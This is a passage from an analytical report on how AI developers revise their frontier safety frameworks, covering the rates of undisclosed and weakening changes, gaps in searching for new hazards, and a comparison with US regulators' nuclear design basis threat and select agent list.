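| OpenAI, Beta to 2 | 42 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
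| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, 2025 to 2026 | 21 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% | 25% |
| xAI, four revisions | 88 | 43 | 23 | 22 | No account | No account |

Across the eight revisions with an account, 64% of material changes were silent on the strict reading and 30% on the lenient one. About a third of changes were silent only on the strict reading, so a reader of the account would know roughly where to look but not what change to expect. Zhu excluded xAI from both rates because it published no accounts. Counting all 88 of xAI's changes as silent would raise the rates to 71% and 43%.

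Longer explanations were only weakly associated with lower rates. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 ran to more than 14,000 words and had a strict rate of 67%, while Google DeepMind used 358 words for version 3.1 and had the lowest rate of all. Developers that listed more separate items tended to have lower rates (a rank correlation of −0.58, against −0.24 for the number of words), but eight revisions are too few to be confident about either figure. The rates also depend on how finely the text is divided, since the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20% when Zhu counted whole sections instead of single commitments.

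Of the 306 material changes developers made to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. Of all 536 commitments Zhu traced from the older versions, developers weakened, removed or relocated about 43%, strengthened about 14% and made no material change to the rest.

The 75% also leaves out 173 new commitments. With these included, weakenings are about 48% of all material changes, or 55% without Meta. Meta added 57 of the new commitments in a single revision, more than twice as many as any other revision added.

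I don't think any of these percentages can show whether the frameworks have become weaker overall, because each change counts the same. Anthropic's decision to give up its promise to pause training if its security was inadequate counts as one weakening, and so does Microsoft's decision to discuss improvements to its framework every twelve months instead of every six.

A weakening can also be a correction. If a developer raises its biological threshold because a good study showed it was too low, it has weakened a commitment by Zhu's definition. Developers may also have promised too much in their first frameworks out of caution. Drift or convenience could explain why weakenings outnumber strengthenings, but so could developers discovering which of their promises were impractical.

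### Changes to hazards and thresholds

Most of the changes Zhu counted have little to do with hazards. Of about 480 material changes, 30 concern the scope of evaluation, meaning which abilities or hazards a developer tests for, and 69 concern thresholds and triggers. The rest cover areas such as test methods, security and who makes decisions.

Developers seem to have been somewhat more open about changes to their hazard lists than about other changes. The strict rate for scope was 46%, the lowest of Zhu's nine categories, compared with 78% for governance. For thresholds, the strict rate was 60% but the lenient rate was only 18%, so developers usually at least hinted that a threshold had changed. The samples are small. Only 28 scope changes came with an account, and the 95% interval for their strict rate runs from 30% to 64%. Zhu draws no conclusion from the differences between categories.

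The count of 69 includes rules about when to run tests, so it overstates how often developers moved a danger threshold. Zhu excluded statements that only define a term or describe a risk, because they don't commit the developer to anything. A developer could therefore rewrite its account of who would attack and how without adding to the count.

Zhu's totals exclude seven revisions that contain several changes to hazards. In one, Google DeepMind replaced autonomy with deceptive alignment. In others, Anthropic split its threshold for automated research and rewrote its threshold for novel weapons. Zhu also reports direction by revision and by developer but not by category, so the 75% share of loosenings may not hold for changes to hazards.

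Developers sometimes changed a framework without issuing a new version. Zhu found nine files that a developer had replaced under the same label. Most of the edits were trivial, but in March 2025 Meta narrowed the scope of its whole framework this way. The original covered models that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced ones. Meta deleted "match or", so the replacement covered only models that exceed them.

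### Vagueness about weakenings

Zhu's most suggestive result is that developers disclosed weakenings less fully than strengthenings. On the strict reading, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. A gap that large would be unlikely by chance if the changes were independent (p = 0.022). On the lenient reading, the gap almost disappears, with 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings silent (p = 0.74). The table, calculated from Zhu's totals, shows where the difference arises.

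| | Weakenings (187) | Strengthenings (54) | Additions (151) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | 30% | 48% | 38% |
| Partially announced | 37% | 22% | 35% |
| Silent | 33% | 30% | 27% |

Developers did not mention weakenings about as often as they did not mention strengthenings. But when they did mention a weakening, they were less likely to make clear that it was one. For example, Zhu counted Google DeepMind's claim to have "sharpened" its definitions as only a partial announcement, because readers would not learn from it that the threshold for automated research no longer included a figure.

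Zhu attributes the gap to decoupling, an idea from the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan and, later, Nils Brunsson. They described organisations whose actual work diverges from the formal structure they show outsiders. Such an organisation would describe the safeguards it adds and say less about those it loosens. Structural secrecy, in which specialists don't see the whole, could explain why many changes are missing from an account, but not why the unfavourable ones are described more vaguely. Zhu does not infer that anyone meant to hide anything, since the people who write changelogs may be the ones who championed the new safeguards.

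However, most of the gap comes from Google DeepMind, which fully announced 11 of its 17 strengthenings but none of its 23 weakenings across its two traced revisions. For the other companies, the strict rates are 65% for weakenings and 59% for strengthenings, a difference that chance could easily produce. The counts are therefore little evidence of decoupling across the industry, though it may describe how Google DeepMind presents its revisions.

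Zhu points out that the gap is in the same direction in seven of the eight revisions, which would happen about 4% of the time if each revision were equally likely to go either way. But for Anthropic's version 3.0 the rates are 77% and 75%, and the second is based on only four strengthenings. If Zhu had coded one of those four differently, the count would be six of eight, which would happen about 14% of the time.

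The gap in disclosure may also have more innocent explanations. A developer that trims details from a dozen clauses may say only that it revised the section, whereas a new safeguard usually has a name. The developer would then be vaguer about weakenings even if it didn't want to hide anything. Zhu's rule of counting mixed changes as weakenings could have the same effect, because a developer that reports only the half that strengthened a commitment has partially announced a weakening. Without the 54 mixed changes, the share of weakenings falls from 75% to 70%, but Zhu doesn't say what happens to the gap in disclosure.

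The gap depends on the line between "announced" and "partially announced", where the coders disagreed most. Zhu was the only human coder. Claude models helped with the first coding and did the independent checks. On a sample of changes, two of these models agreed with Zhu's announcement codes at 0.59 and 0.60, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The usual minimum for even tentative conclusions is 0.667. Anthropic, which makes Claude, also made 42% of the changes used to calculate the silent revision rates, so a check by people with no connection to Zhu or Anthropic would be useful, and Zhu has published the materials for one.

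The strict headline rate is more robust than the lenient one. When Zhu re-examined the disputed codes, the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%, while the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%. The 64% is therefore the safer figure to quote, provided the reader knows it includes partial announcements. It is hard to say whether 64% is bad, because nobody has made the same count for, say, airlines' safety manuals or banks' risk policies.

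### Looking for hazards that are not on the list

Zhu's method can detect a hazard that disappears from a framework, but not one that no developer has ever listed. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025) has some evidence on whether developers look for such hazards. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks from 0 to 100% on 65 criteria they adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The median overall score was 18%, and the highest was 34%, for version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework.

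Developers received some of their lowest scores for finding unknown hazards before release. Stelling and colleagues wanted them to commit to a process for this, such as open-ended testing by people with enough time, access and expertise. Nine of the twelve developers scored zero. The other three, Amazon, Nvidia and the Emirati company G42, scored 10% or less. Nvidia, for example, got credit for saying that it may test for "emerging risks".

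Meta scored much better, at 63%, on looking for new hazards after release. It planned workshops with outside experts to identify new catastrophic outcomes, and new tests for whatever they found. This makes it more credible that Meta later added loss of control partly because of its own analysis, although it also had legal reasons.

OpenAI's 2025 edition, by contrast, drops the "dedicated workstream" for adding new categories of risk that the company promised in 2023, when it said that its list was "almost certainly not exhaustive". This may matter more than the removal of any single hazard, because the workstream was OpenAI's main provision for hazards it hadn't yet thought of. It served the same practical purpose as the catch-all that some philosophers recommend.

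The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that compares AI companies' safety practices, judged the same frameworks more generously. It credited Google DeepMind with promising to "continue to assess whether there are other risk domains", and Anthropic and OpenAI with paying outsiders to report flaws. I think the lower scores are fairer, because Google DeepMind stated an intention but no procedure, and outsiders who look for flaws in a product mostly find new ways to cause harms the company already knows about.

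However, both comparisons mainly cover what companies wrote, and a company may look for new hazards without having promised to. Someone at Google DeepMind must have been looking when it added manipulation, and someone at Anthropic when it added sabotage. The low scores mean that outsiders can't tell how developers search and might not notice if they stopped.

Developers also did poorly at explaining why they left known hazards out, with only OpenAI, Anthropic and G42 scoring above 10%. Cohere, a Canadian developer, did explain that it excluded nuclear and radiological weapons and self-replication because research on them lacked mature methods and clear threat models. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic excluded persuasion from version 2.2 because it was "not yet sufficiently understood". But Anthropic was similarly unsure about cyberattack and still listed it for investigation,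 so uncertainty alone can't explain why it treated the two differently.

### A duty to list every change

The justifications that existing laws require can be very general, so Zhu proposes also requiring developers to list each material change and its direction, in a form readers can check against the text. Requiring justifications does not seem to have been enough so far. The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions before California's law took effect and 67% for the five after it, though eight revisions are too few to show what effect the law had.

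Publishing a redline would meet most of the proposed duty with almost no effort. Zhu tested this on Anthropic's revision from version 3.0 to 3.1, which contained five material changes. The redline showed all five, while a reader of Anthropic's prose summaries would have missed two of them on the strict reading. But six of the redline's fifteen marked passages were editorial, and Anthropic did not state the direction of two of the five material changes anywhere.

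Developers would sometimes find it hard to state the direction of a change. Whether Anthropic raised or lowered its threshold for automated research in version 3.1 depends on how fast progress would be without AI's help, which nobody knows. In such a case, a developer could acceptably enter "unclear", which would usefully warn readers. A developer could also bury an important change in a long list. Meta's 2026 revision would have needed 81 entries, so putting changes to hazards and thresholds first would help.

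Zhu's proposal would make changes much easier to trace. With it, a reader of version 3.0 would have learned at once that Anthropic had dropped nuclear weapons as a hazard and deleted its list of abilities under investigation. But a complete list of changes would not show whether a developer had a good reason, applied it consistently, anticipated later events or assigned anyone to review a dropped hazard. For example, OpenAI announced that it had removed persuasion but did not say which of its criteria persuasion failed.

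Readers also couldn't judge the timing of a change from the list alone. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI's draft framework of February 2025 had capability thresholds. In July xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattack, and in August it published the final framework without them. The entry "cyber thresholds removed" would be accurate, but readers would also need Grok 4's test results to see why the removal was suspicious.

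It seems reasonable to ask developers for more than a list of their changes to hazards. In the twelve revisions Zhu traced, developers made 99 material changes to the scope of evaluation or to thresholds and triggers, or about eight per revision. That is few enough that a developer could give a specific reason for each change, along with the latest test results and the finding that would lead it to reverse the change.

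## A precedent: the US nuclear regulator's design basis threat

People who compare AI safety frameworks usually have only the published versions. Government auditors once examined how the US nuclear regulator had revised its description of a terrorist attack, and they also had the drafts, the intelligence analysis and the industry's objections.

### The attack that plants must repel

The design basis threat is the attack that every commercial nuclear power plant in the United States must be able to defend against. It specifies the number of attackers and their training, weapons and tactics. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), an independent agency led by five commissioners, wrote the first one in the late 1970s. Plant owners design their security around it, and the NRC tests that security with mock attacks.

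Terrorists could mount a larger attack than the design basis threat, but the NRC requires plants to defend only against what a private security force can reasonably be expected to handle. A 1967 rule, written when officials worried that Cuba might attack a plant in Florida, also exempts plants from defending against an "enemy of the United States". The NRC therefore has to judge both what attackers might do and who should stop them.

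The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed this work in *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006). The NRC gathers no intelligence itself, so its threat assessment staff read reports from intelligence and law enforcement agencies. They normally send the commissioners a review twice a year. From 1999 the staff developed screening questions for deciding whether a weapon or tactic belonged in the design basis threat. The questions covered which groups had used it, how often, against what kind of target, and whether in a stable country or a war zone. The staff make recommendations, and the commissioners decide by majority vote.

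Before 2001, the NRC had revised the design basis threat once, adding a vehicle bomb after the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center and a vehicle intrusion at a nuclear plant the same year. It began a second revision after the attacks of September 2001, whose planners had at first considered targeting nuclear plants.

Intelligence about attacks on nuclear plants was scarce, so the staff had to extrapolate. They based the number of attackers on the size of terrorist cells worldwide, but that size depends on what counts as one attack. For example, nineteen hijackers took part in the September 2001 attacks. NRC's *Design Basis Threat* (2007) later explained that one US government report described four separate but coordinated hijackings, while the FBI counted a single act by four teams. The group size is 19 if the hijackings count as one attack and about five if they count as four.

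### What changed between the draft and the vote

In January 2003 the staff sent a draft to the nuclear industry, other federal agencies and the affected states. The staff asked the industry what private guards could reasonably defend against and how much that would cost. The Nuclear Energy Institute, which represents the industry, objected to three elements of the draft. It estimated that defending against one proposed weapon would cost each site $1 million to $7 million at first and up to $2 million a year afterwards. For all 65 sites, that is $65 million to $455 million at first and up to $130 million a year afterwards.

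The staff revised their draft, and the commissioners voted in April.

| Element | Industry's objection | Staff's final recommendation | Commissioners' decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | None reported | Increase it to within the range of most known terrorist cells | Accepted |
| Vehicle bomb | Unlikely at that size; some sites lacked land for barriers | Reduce it to the size the industry proposed | Accepted |
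| Weapons | Too expensive to defend against; typical of an enemy state | Remove several | Removed two more |
| Violent insider | No cost-effective defence | Keep | Kept, but said that vetting and monitoring employees could make one less likely |
| Weight each attacker carries | None reported | Set it by how fast attackers need to move | Reduced |

The staff explained that they had removed weapons that terrorists had rarely used. They kept one that terrorists had used widely since the 1970s, but the commissioners removed it. In their decision memorandum, the commissioners gave no reason for removing the two weapons. One commissioner had written in his vote that such weapons were typical of an enemy of the United States. Another agreed that the use of these weapons had become more likely, but wanted the staff to study whether private guards could reasonably be expected to defend against them.

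The 2003 threat was more demanding than the previous version, with more attackers, more weapons and a larger bomb. But every change GAO describes between the January draft and the final vote made it less demanding.

### The auditors' verdict and the NRC's reply

GAO called the process "generally logical and well defined" but had two criticisms. The first was that the staff who analysed the intelligence were hearing the industry's objections at the same time. They made changes that the industry wanted "even though the intelligence information had not changed". NRC officials said the changes came from further analysis of that information and of what defences were reasonable. Both accounts could be true, because analysts can read the same reports differently the second time, but nobody can now tell whether they would have done so without the objections.

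GAO concluded that the process had created the appearance of industry influence and that the influence might have been real. Danielle Brian of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, went further in *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian before House Subcommittee on National Security*, telling Congress that GAO had detailed "the inappropriate influence of the nuclear industry". GAO's evidence does not establish that such influence occurred.

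GAO's second criticism was that the commissioners had no explicit criteria for deciding what a private force could reasonably defend against. GAO accepted that they should consider the question, but wanted them to state which factors mattered and how much. It also recommended that a different office collect the industry's views.

In its reply, the NRC rejected "any implication of arbitrariness". It said it had combined analysis and consultation in 2003 to improve security quickly after the attacks, and had since gone back to doing the analysis first. It argued that detailed criteria could unduly restrict the commissioners' judgement, and that their voting record explained their decisions well enough. GAO had read the voting record and disagreed, because individual commissioners had used different criteria.

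GAO later marked all its recommendations as implemented. The NRC did give another branch the job of first evaluating the industry's comments. For the recommendation on criteria, GAO cited the NRC's 2007 rule. That seems generous, because in that rule the NRC clarified the exemption for enemy states but again rejected "detailed, prescriptive criteria".

### Twelve factors from Congress

In August 2005 Congress ordered the NRC to revise the design basis threat through a public rulemaking within 18 months. *Design basis threat rulemaking* (U.S. Code, 2005) lists twelve factors that the NRC "shall consider", so the agency had to consider them all but did not have to adopt any.

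| Factor | What the NRC did in the 2007 rule |
|---|---|
| The events of September 2001 | Described attackers as willing to kill or be killed, and able to work in several groups |
| Physical, cyber, biochemical and other threats | Added cyberattack; kept incapacitating agents |
| Large attacks by coordinated teams | Added several groups using several entry points |
| Help from several employees | Changed the wording to allow more than one insider |
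| Suicide attacks | Stated explicitly what it had long assumed |
| Attacks by water and air | Added waterborne bombs; left out air attack |
| Large explosives and modern weapons | Allowed a more flexible range of weapons; kept the details secret |
| Attackers who know the plant | Added knowledge of which equipment to target |
| Long fires | Left them out, as a result of an attack and not a feature of the attackers |
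| Attacks on spent fuel in transit | Dealt with them in a separate order and a planned rule |
| Emergency planning | Dealt with it in separate programmes |
| Theft of nuclear material | Covered it in a second design basis threat, for certain fuel facilities |

About 820 of the 919 comments the NRC received asked for steel barriers or similar protection against aircraft. The NRC refused, explaining that shooting down an aircraft takes military weapons and is therefore the armed forces' job, while other agencies handle aviation security. It had ordered plants to prepare to limit the damage from a crash, and it rehearsed an aircraft attack with the military, the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security in March 2006. OpenAI similarly argued that society should deal with persuasion, but it did not say who would do what.

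The NRC explained its omissions because Congress had named the factors and the public had commented on them. Anthropic faced no such demand for an explanation when it left cyberattack off its list of thresholds.

The NRC also wrote that it could not legally consider cost when deciding how much protection is adequate, and that it had not done so in this rulemaking. But GAO had found that some commissioners considered cost in 2003, and the 2007 rule largely turned the 2003 requirements into a general regulation. If cost influenced which weapons the commissioners removed in 2003, it could have affected the 2007 rule even if no one considered it again.

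The NRC's *Final Rulemaking to Revise 10 CFR 73.1, Design Basis Threat (DBT) Requirements* (2007) includes each commissioner's vote and comments. Four commissioners approved the rule, and a fifth, Gregory Jaczko, approved it only in part. In May 2007, two groups opposed to the rule asked a federal appeals court to review it (Public Citizen, *Petition for Review*, 2007).

### Whether the six tests reach the same verdict

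Applying this report's six tests for AI developers' revisions to the NRC's changes leads readily to GAO's second criticism. The staff removed some weapons because terrorists rarely used them. If the commissioners had applied that reasoning consistently, they would have kept the weapon that terrorists had used for decades, but they removed it. The Department of Energy, which guards comparable sites, used similar intelligence to estimate the number of attackers but listed several weapons that the NRC left out. An outsider who knew these facts would want to see the NRC's criteria.

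The problem in GAO's first criticism is harder to catch with the reason test. The staff's main reason for a smaller vehicle bomb was that terrorists had rarely used one as large as the draft proposed. That reason is about the hazard, so it would pass the test. GAO had grounds for suspicion because it knew that the industry had asked for exactly the new size.

The timing test would also miss the problem if an outsider had only the old and new versions, because the NRC tightened the design basis threat after a terrorist attack. If she also had the January draft, she would see that the staff loosened some elements within three months of hearing objections, and that the commissioners loosened more. If these changes were honest corrections, some of them should have tightened the threat.

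The NRC followed up well on the weapons it had removed. The commissioners ordered a study of the defences against one of them and the costs involved, and told the staff to keep assessing threats that were not on the list. None of the AI developers has promised as much for a hazard it dropped. However, the commissioners expected a period of "regulatory stability", so they were unlikely to return a weapon to the list soon.

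There is little evidence about whether the NRC can foresee new threats. It made its first two revisions of the design basis threat after attacks or intrusions. Mock attacks show whether guards can repel the attack it describes, but they provide no evidence that terrorists would attack that way.

GAO could trace most of the changes, although it could not find an agreed reason for removing the two weapons. The public could not see any of the details.

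GAO's main recommendation was to separate the job of assessing a hazard from the job of hearing what it would cost to address it. None of the six tests covers this. Readers could ask an AI developer whether it separates the two jobs, even without seeing its drafts, and the answer would help them decide how far to trust its stated reasons.

### What the auditors had

GAO's auditors compared four versions of the design basis threat: the one in force before the revision, the January draft, the staff's April recommendations and the commissioners' final text. They read the staff's reports on terrorist capabilities, the industry's written objections and the commissioners' votes. They also interviewed the head of the threat assessment staff and three of the four commissioners who had voted. When the NRC blacked out other agencies' secrets, the auditors asked to see selected passages, and all but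 one of the agencies agreed.

People outside AI developers have almost none of this information. Suppose a company's researchers propose a strict threshold, and its product team persuades them to loosen it before publication. If the published threshold is still stricter than the old one, an outsider comparing the two editions will see that the threshold was tightened but miss that the proposal was weakened, as she would have with the NRC in 2003.

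Even with all this evidence, GAO could not say whether the industry had influenced the staff's analysis. Similarly, access to a developer's drafts would show which changes followed new evidence and which followed an objection, but it would not settle every question about the developer's motives.

### Differences from AI

The NRC revised its design basis threat twice in about 25 years, whereas Anthropic issued nine versions of its safety framework in less than three years. GAO published its review almost three years after the 2003 revision. An audit of an AI framework that took that long would probably describe a version the developer had already replaced several times.

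The NRC is also separate from the companies that pay for security. When they objected to the cost, they did so in writing, so GAO could read their objections. An AI developer assesses the hazard, sets the threshold and pays for the safeguards itself, so a similar objection might only be spoken in a meeting.

Another difference is secrecy. The NRC keeps details such as specific weapons in classified or restricted documents, which it can update without changing the public rule. In 2005 and 2006 it shared drafts of these with the industry's representative and two states, which had the necessary clearance, but not with the public. AI developers have a similar reason to withhold details of a biological threshold, but it is much weaker for automated research, where explaining why a threshold moved would rarely help an attacker.

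### The list of dangerous pathogens

The United States does publish its list of select agents, the dangerous pathogens and toxins that laboratories may hold only under federal regulation. The Departments of Agriculture and of Health and Human Services maintain the list under criteria set by law. They must review and republish it every two years, revising it as necessary, according to the Federal Register (2024).

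In December 2024 the departments removed five agents, including three species of *Brucella*, bacteria that infect livestock and people. When APHIS, the agriculture department's inspection service, proposed the removals, it said that the agents posed little risk to animal health or the economy because modern production practices made them unlikely to spread, and that lifting the restrictions would help research on vaccines and diagnostics. A reader can assess the claim about the hazard separately from the claim about the restrictions' effect on research. The first claim also implies that an agent should be restored if farming changes so that the disease could spread easily again.

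APHIS's statement about animals does not establish the risk to people, so the health department's role matters for *Brucella*. The agriculture and health departments had both listed the three species, and they removed them in parallel rules. The rules took effect on 16 January 2025, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Changes to the Select Agent and Toxin List* (2024).

A fixed review schedule does not guarantee a quick decision. The departments began this review within two years of finishing the previous one, as the law requires, but APHIS's *Agricultural Bioterrorism Protection Act of 2002* (2024) has a docket number from 2019. Until the change took effect, laboratories working on *Brucella* vaccines still faced restrictions that the departments no longer considered necessary.
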